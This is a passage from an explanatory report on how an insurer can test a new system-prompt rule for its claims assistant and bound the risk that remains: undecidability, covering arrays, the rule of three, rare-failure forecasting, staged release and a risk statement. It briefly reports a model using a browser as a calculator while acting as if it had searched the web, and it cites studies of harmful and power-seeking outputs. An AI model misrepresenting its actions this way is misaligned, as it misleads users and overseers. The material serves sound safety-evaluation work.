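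But these methods slowed the network and often had too little information to find a good solution. Many simply ended the call, which Calder and colleagues think may be reasonable because a single call is cheap. The methods would also be hard to reproduce for a prompt. Telephone features are separate pieces of software that send messages, so a program can detect when two of them respond to the same event. The insurer's rules are all text in one context, and the model produces a single reply that doesn't show which rules influenced it.

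### The undecidability argument

Some theorists go further and argue that checks of this kind are impossible no matter how much computing power is available. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem, which states roughly that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no single algorithm can give the right answer for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it adds one to whatever number it receives.

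Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can identify every program that would take a harmful action. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose the harmful action is deleting a file, and a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever do it. For any program P, you could write a new program that simulates P without letting it touch real files, then deletes a file if P stops. The checker's answer for the new program would tell us whether P stops. That would solve the halting problem, so the perfect checker can't exist.

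The theorem could apply to prompts if prompts can act as programs. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can compute anything a computer can if it gets the right prompt.

Their proof makes several assumptions that don't hold for the insurer's assistant. They designed the network by hand instead of training it on text. Its arithmetic is exact, and it attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, while real models use a weighted mix of many. The proof also allows the input and the model's written reasoning to be as long as the computation requires.

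Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) come closer to practice in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* by using a trained model, Llama 4. They used an automated search to find a system prompt that makes the model follow all 1,857 rules of a simple system that can run any program. But they set the temperature to zero, and the system's memory is a string of text that can grow without limit, of which the model reads only a small part at a time.

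Lewandowski and colleagues also tested all 1,857 rules in that system prompt, which was possible because each rule has an input of two symbols and one correct output. Yet no algorithm can determine, for every starting text, whether the process of repeatedly applying these rules will ever stop. Every individual step is known, so the undecidability comes from the unlimited memory.

The insurer's assistant has a maximum context length, its replies stop at a limit, and its chats end. If the context holds 200,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs has about a million digits, but it is still finite. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that when programs have limits on their running time and number of states, trying every case can decide questions about their behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible in principle to screen a fixed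 model with a fixed prompt exhaustively, but there are far too many cases to try.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only when an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden texts form a finite set, so a perfect filter exists. But for some policies, no algorithm can construct that filter for every maximum length. This doesn't show that the filter for a particular system is unavailable or requires a lot of resources. The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate, so an imperfect filter can still make very few mistakes.

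An agent that writes programs, runs them and stores the results in files is closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its computer also has finite memory, but that does little to help anyone predict what a complicated script will do.

If the obstacle to exhaustive screening is the number of cases rather than undecidability, the insurer can make some guarantees possible by restricting what the assistant can do. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, the insurer's software could refuse to open a claim record until the customer has passed the identity check, whatever the prompt says. It would be much harder to guarantee that the assistant mentions every exception that matters, because someone has to judge which exceptions matter to each customer.

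### Faults with few causes

Software testers have a good way to avoid running such huge numbers of tests. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US standards institute NIST, and his colleagues found that software faults mostly involve only a few factors. A web page might fail only in one browser with one language setting, regardless of everything else on the computer. If no fault needs more than three factors, a covering array that includes every combination of settings for any three factors will trigger every fault, and it could take a few dozen tests instead of a million.

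The insurer could apply this to the circumstances of a conversation instead of the rules. All 41 rules would stay in the prompt, so the tests would match what customers use. The team could list ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the assistant declines the claim, whether the customer is distressed and whether an exception applies. They have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen conversations can include every pair. (If some circumstances can't occur together, the team may need a few more.)

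However, a covering array can reliably reveal a fault only if the fault appears whenever its factors are present, and a language model is less predictable than that. If the assistant leaves out an exception in 30% of the relevant replies, a single test will miss the problem 70% of the time. The team would have to run the conversation nine times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. A failure that occurs in 3% of replies would take 99 runs, or about 600 replies for all six conversations, which is still practical.

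A bigger problem is that the tester has to list the factors. An ordinary program may have a settings menu that shows most of them, but in a customer's message, the factor that matters could be a spelling mistake, the order of two questions or a passing remark about a holiday. The array covers pairs of listed factors, but it can't rule out problems caused by anything else.

It's also unclear whether faults in prompts involve as few factors as faults in code. Programmers usually write conditions that test only a few things at once, such as whether a claim is both declined and worth more than £500, so a few factors probably trigger most faults. But a language model can draw on its whole context for every token. If compliance falls because the prompt contains too many rules, no single pair or trio of rules is responsible, and a covering array of small strength may not reveal the cause.

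Some evidence points the other way. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), including Kuhn, studied three simple machine-learning models trained on tables of income, mushroom and breast cancer data. They looked for the smallest set of features that determined each prediction, and found that most predictions depended on only some of the features. So a system that learns from data can also depend on a limited number of factors. But a table has a fixed set of columns, unlike a customer's message, and the smallest set may contain more than two or three features.

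Many of the known conflicts between prompt rules also look simple, but people are more likely to find and explain simple cases. Claude Code's task-list contradiction involves two instructions and one circumstance, committing code. The conflict over the insurer's appeals notice needs only the word limit, the legal rule and a declined claim. If a side effect needed eight factors, users might see it once, fail to reproduce it and put it down to chance. Bug reports for ordinary software probably have some of the same bias.

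To test whether Kuhn's finding applies to prompts, researchers could collect a few hundred side effects from different assistants, reduce each to the smallest set of rules and circumstances that still produces it, and count the factors. They would need to find the side effects by random testing, because a sample taken from user reports would consist mostly of simple ones. If nearly all the side effects involved three factors or fewer, the insurer could put much more trust in a covering array.

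Even a favourable result would not help with a circumstance that the insurer left off its list. The six conversations could include every pair of the ten listed circumstances and still leave out a house that had stood empty for six weeks.

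## The risk that remains and how to handle it

The team can't test for a failure nobody has thought of. But if it has tested for a failure and never seen it happen, it can work out how common that failure could still be. This is part of describing the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and safeguards.

### When every test is clean

Suppose the team worries that the assistant might tell a customer about someone else's claim. It runs 3,000 test conversations, and this never happens. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

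(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients and never seen a certain complication.

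After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1%. If the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, that still allows up to 200 disclosures a month. The true number may well be zero. The bound means only that any higher rate would have produced at least one disclosure in the tests more than 95% of the time. A rate of one in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of producing none in the tests, but would affect about 20 customers a month. The team would need 600,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to one disclosure a month.

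*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds gives a more pessimistic result than intended at the 5% level. If the team bounded 40 kinds of failure at 0.1% each and added the bounds, it would get 4%. But if the same 3,000 conversations contained none of the 40, the team can treat "any of the 40" as a single failure and bound their combined rate at 0.1%.

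The bound holds only for conversations like the ones tested. If all 3,000 were in English, it doesn't cover customers who write in Polish. The conversations must also be independent. Ten runs of each of 300 situations may count as little more than 300 trials, which would raise the bound to 1%.

If the grader detects only half of all disclosures, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 400 a month. The team can measure the grader's detection rate by planting known disclosures among the replies and counting how many it catches. The bound no longer applies once the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt.

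*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries, and calls the result a first-order approximation. It also shows that the result depends on what counts as a failure. Its strict definition includes only harmful replies, while its broader ones add failures to refuse and gibberish. The insurer has to make the same kind of choice, such as whether merely confirming that a neighbour has made a claim counts as a disclosure.

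### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The rule of three works only for a failure that testers have defined. For failures that nobody has defined, testers can borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software by treating each kind of behaviour as a species and each test as a chance to discover one.

Suppose a reader compares 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of old and new replies and sorts every unwelcome change by kind. Vague dates turn up nine times, missing greetings six times and abrupt apologies twice. Another five kinds turn up once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply shows a kind the reader hasn't seen is:

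kinds seen exactly once / replies read = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

This works because the reader could have read the same replies in any order. If one of those five changes had come last, it would have been a kind the reader had not yet seen, and this is true of none of the other replies. The next reply should therefore have about a 5 in 1,000 chance of containing a new kind of change. In 200,000 conversations a month, about 1,000 would contain a kind of change that the reader never saw.

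The estimate doesn't measure how many unseen kinds there are or how bad they are. It also varies by chance, since the reader could easily have found two or nine one-off kinds instead of five. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/*n*. With 1,000 replies, that bound alone would allow a typical error of about three percentage points, six times the estimate, though the method seems to do much better in practice. The estimate also depends on how the reader groups the replies. A reader who splits "vague dates" into nine kinds will get a much higher figure.

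According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if testing has found no errors, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour can also serve as an upper limit on the chance of finding an error, because any error would be a new kind of behaviour. To make this estimate, whoever reads the replies has to sort all of them by kind, including the good ones.

The estimate doesn't work for the open reading in *Arbiter*, because Mason told each model not to repeat earlier findings. That instruction guarantees that every finding appears exactly once, so the formula always gives a 100% chance that the next one is new. To use the estimate, Mason would have to let several models read the prompt independently and count how often they found the same thing.

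### Forecasting the worst case

The rule of three counts a near miss the same as a perfectly safe reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a test that found no failures. They estimate how likely each test message is to cause the failure, even if it never has, and use the highest estimates to forecast how likely the worst message in a much larger set would be to cause it.

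Suppose that, of the team's 1,000 test messages, the most dangerous has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disclosure and the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance. So as messages become ten times rarer, the number of zeros halves, from four to two. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 messages will have one zero, or a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have half a zero, or about 1 in 3. In symbols, if one message in *n* has at least probability *p* of causing the failure, the method assumes that for the most dangerous messages:

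ln(−ln *p*) = *a* − *b* × ln *n*

Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten most dangerous test messages and extended it. They tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. So most forecasts are good but some are useless, and a team wouldn't know which kind it had. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

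The researchers also tested the method on system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 of them, for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and the researchers forecast how strongly the worst prompt would push the model towards, for example, power-seeking answers. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 when no prompt in the test had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, but the result suggests the method isn't limited to deliberate attacks.

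To use it, the insurer would have to estimate very small probabilities for individual messages, which takes more than one reply per message. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several models 313 harmful questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

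A language model judged those answers, and even a very good judge will make some mistakes over 10,000 answers per question. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would appear to have produced at least one harmful answer. The judge was probably more accurate than that, since the safest of the five models had an answer flagged as harmful for only 17.9% of the questions.

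Generating 10,000 replies per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, they count that answer as one fiftieth. This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which an insurer renting a model usually doesn't have, and they tested it only on fairly small models and single questions.

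They also found that an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, and a probability as low as five in a trillion can't be checked by sampling. Still, a clean result for one wording of a question is only weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

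More basically, the tests may not contain the most dangerous kind of message. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting how likely the worst prompt was to make a model's reply begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

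The test prompts came at random from the same collection as the rest, so the two sets didn't differ systematically, as they would if a company tested in English and released in Polish. If one customer in 5,000 asks about a claim on behalf of a relative with the same surname, a random sample of 1,000 messages will probably include no such question and may reveal nothing about how the assistant handles it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. An insurer that rents its model probably can't do this either.

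### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler kind of forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off at a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release. The insurer's before-and-after test works in much the same way, but with a new prompt instead of a new model.

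When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It predicted the rates themselves less well, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. But it did better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, so it seems most useful when rates change this much, which is when the insurer would need it.

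The worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real service. The insurer might have the same problem if its test copy of the claims database returned shorter records than the real one.

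Replays also miss events too rare to appear in them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would probably not include it.

### How low a rate testing can show

Engineers met this limit with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. On average, it would run for over a million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

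Fixing faults and watching the failure rate drop doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one program and found that the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear. They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. For example, a system that receives one input a day would take just over a year to test if each test took a tenth of a second.

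*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by such testing.

The claims assistant doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and the insurer can run thousands of test conversations at once. But to show that disclosures happen less than once in 10 million conversations, the insurer would need 30 million conversations without a disclosure. Collecting that many from its customers would take twelve and a half years, and the assistant's model would be long out of date by then. The insurer could have a model write the conversations instead, but then the result would depend on how closely the invented customers resemble the real ones.

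### What an undetected effect can do

Some of the remaining harm comes from small losses the team has already accepted. In the final test, the assistant mentioned exceptions in 93% of the replies that needed them, compared with 94% under the old prompt. If 5% of the 200,000 monthly conversations need an exception mentioned, the one-point drop means 100 more customers a month who wrongly think they have cover. The claims department had allowed a drop of up to three points, or 300 more customers a month.

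Rare failures can be worse than common ones. A disclosure to an abusive former partner could put someone in danger, and one such case would matter more than thousands of missing greetings. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations gives only the expected number of failures, so the team has to judge severity separately.

An effect can also fall mostly on one group. Zhou's definition of bias covers differences between groups that no relevant factor justifies, such as an assistant giving fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites. Suppose 4% of the insurer's customers write in Polish, and the new rule makes the assistant omit an additional 20% of the exceptions that affect them. The overall figure would fall by only 0.8 points, well within the allowed loss. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 120 in Polish. If none of the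 3,000 contained a disclosure, the upper bound on the disclosure rate would be 0.1% overall but 2.5% for Polish speakers.

Finally, an unnoticed effect can confuse whoever investigates later, as Claude Code's overlapping faults did in April 2026. If complaints to the insurer rise six months after the word limit is added, staff may blame a more recent change and add three more rules to compensate. Those rules could have side effects of their own, and the original cause would still be there.

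### Safeguards after testing

The insurer can limit the harm from an unknown effect by releasing the rule to a tenth of its customers for the first month. If the rule causes a disclosure in 0.1% of conversations, it would affect about 20 customers instead of 200. The team should choose the customers at random and keep the rest on the old prompt for comparison. Comparing this month with last month could be misleading, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. The team can also leave customers who write in other languages on the old prompt until it has tested the rule in those languages.

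Staged release only helps if someone monitors the areas where harm could appear. The customer-experience team will naturally watch the length of replies, where it expects a change. It also needs to sample replies from the other four domains and track phone calls and appeals. Some harms, such as those from a missing exception, will still take longer than a month to appear.

Reversing the rule quickly limits how long an effect can last. The insurer should keep the old prompt ready and let the engineer on duty restore it without waiting for a meeting. It also needs to decide beforehand what would trigger a reversal. Suppose it reverses the rule whenever fewer than 91% of a weekly sample of 200 relevant replies mention the exception. If the true rate is still 93%, chance alone would trigger a reversal about one week in eight. With 1,000 replies, that would happen less than 1% of the time. A tenth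 of the monthly conversations includes about 1,000 that need an exception, so the first month provides just enough.

Reversing the change doesn't correct the answers customers have already received. The insurer has to record which prompt the AI used for each customer, so that it can find the people who asked about burst pipes and write to them.

Enforcing a rule in code is the strongest safeguard where possible. Besides blocking claim records until a customer passes the identity check, the software could attach the appeals notice whenever the claim record shows a refusal. The model then wouldn't have to write the notice, so the word limit couldn't interfere with it. The code may have faults, but testers can read it and check its few conditions.

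The insurer could also cut the number of rules. Going from 40 to 20 would reduce the number of pairs that might conflict from 780 to 190. One example of this approach is the cut of over 80% to Claude Code's system prompt in July 2026.

Anthropic moved some of that text instead of deleting it. Instructions for reviewing and verifying code went into separate files that the model loads when needed, and advice on using tools went into the tools' descriptions. Anthropic also replaced some strict rules with looser ones. The old rule for comments was to write none by default and never more than one short line. The new rule is to write code that matches the code around it, including how many comments it has. Anthropic says older models had needed the strict rules because their comments were often wrong.

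The lack of a measurable loss doesn't show that 80% of a typical prompt is useless. Anthropic doesn't say how large a loss its coding evaluations could have detected, and many of the insurer's rules exist for legal reasons or to protect distressed customers. Loading instructions only when needed also adds a risk, because the model may not recognise that a customer is distressed and so may not load the instructions for that case. The insurer should test removing a rule the same way it tests adding one.

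### Residual risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes judging residual risk a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life, and to remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand.

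The Act doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk or require zero risk. Judging a prompt's overall risk as well as each individual risk makes sense, because an insurer could accept 40 small losses one at a time and end up with an assistant that nobody would have approved.

This duty applies only to high-risk systems, and it is among the last parts of the Act to take effect. For insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about home insurance claims is probably not on the list, though a lawyer should confirm this. The insurer can still use Article 9 as a model for its own records.

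### A risk statement for the 80-word rule

A risk statement puts the test results, the gaps and the decisions in one place, so that the people accepting the risk know what they are accepting. It should be short enough for them to read. The insurer's might look like this:

| Question | Statement |
|---|---|
| What is changing? | We are adding "Keep chat messages to customers under 80 words, not counting legal notices, exceptions that affect the customer, or the offer of a human adviser." We are removing "Keep answers brief". |
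| What did we check? | We compared the new rule with every other rule and with a list of known conflict patterns. We ran 40 before-and-after checks, covering all five domains and eight unwritten requirements. |
| What did we find? | The assistant mentions exceptions in 93% of the replies that need them, down from 94%. It offers an adviser to 95% of distressed customers, as before. Any fall in identity checks is probably no more than 0.7 points. |
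| What have we bounded? | No customer received details of another customer's claim in 3,000 separate test conversations. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean 200 cases a month after full release. This covers only text chats in English of up to ten turns, with the current model. |
| What did we not examine? | We did not test other languages, photographs or longer chats. We do not know how shorter replies will affect phone calls or appeals. There may be kinds of failure that none of our checks covers. |
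| What limits the harm? | Software blocks claim records until the customer passes the identity check. For the first month, only a tenth of customers who write in English will get the new prompt. Staff will review replies from all five domains every week. |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The head of claims accepts the loss of exceptions. The data protection office accepts the bound on disclosures. The director of customer services accepts the untested conditions and the risk as a whole. |
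| What triggers reversal? | The engineer on duty will restore the old prompt after one confirmed disclosure, or if fewer than 910 of 1,000 relevant replies mention the exception, or if fewer than 930 of 1,000 distressed customers get the offer of an adviser. |
| When does this statement lapse? | It lapses when the model, the prompt or the format of the claim records changes. The team must then repeat the tests. |
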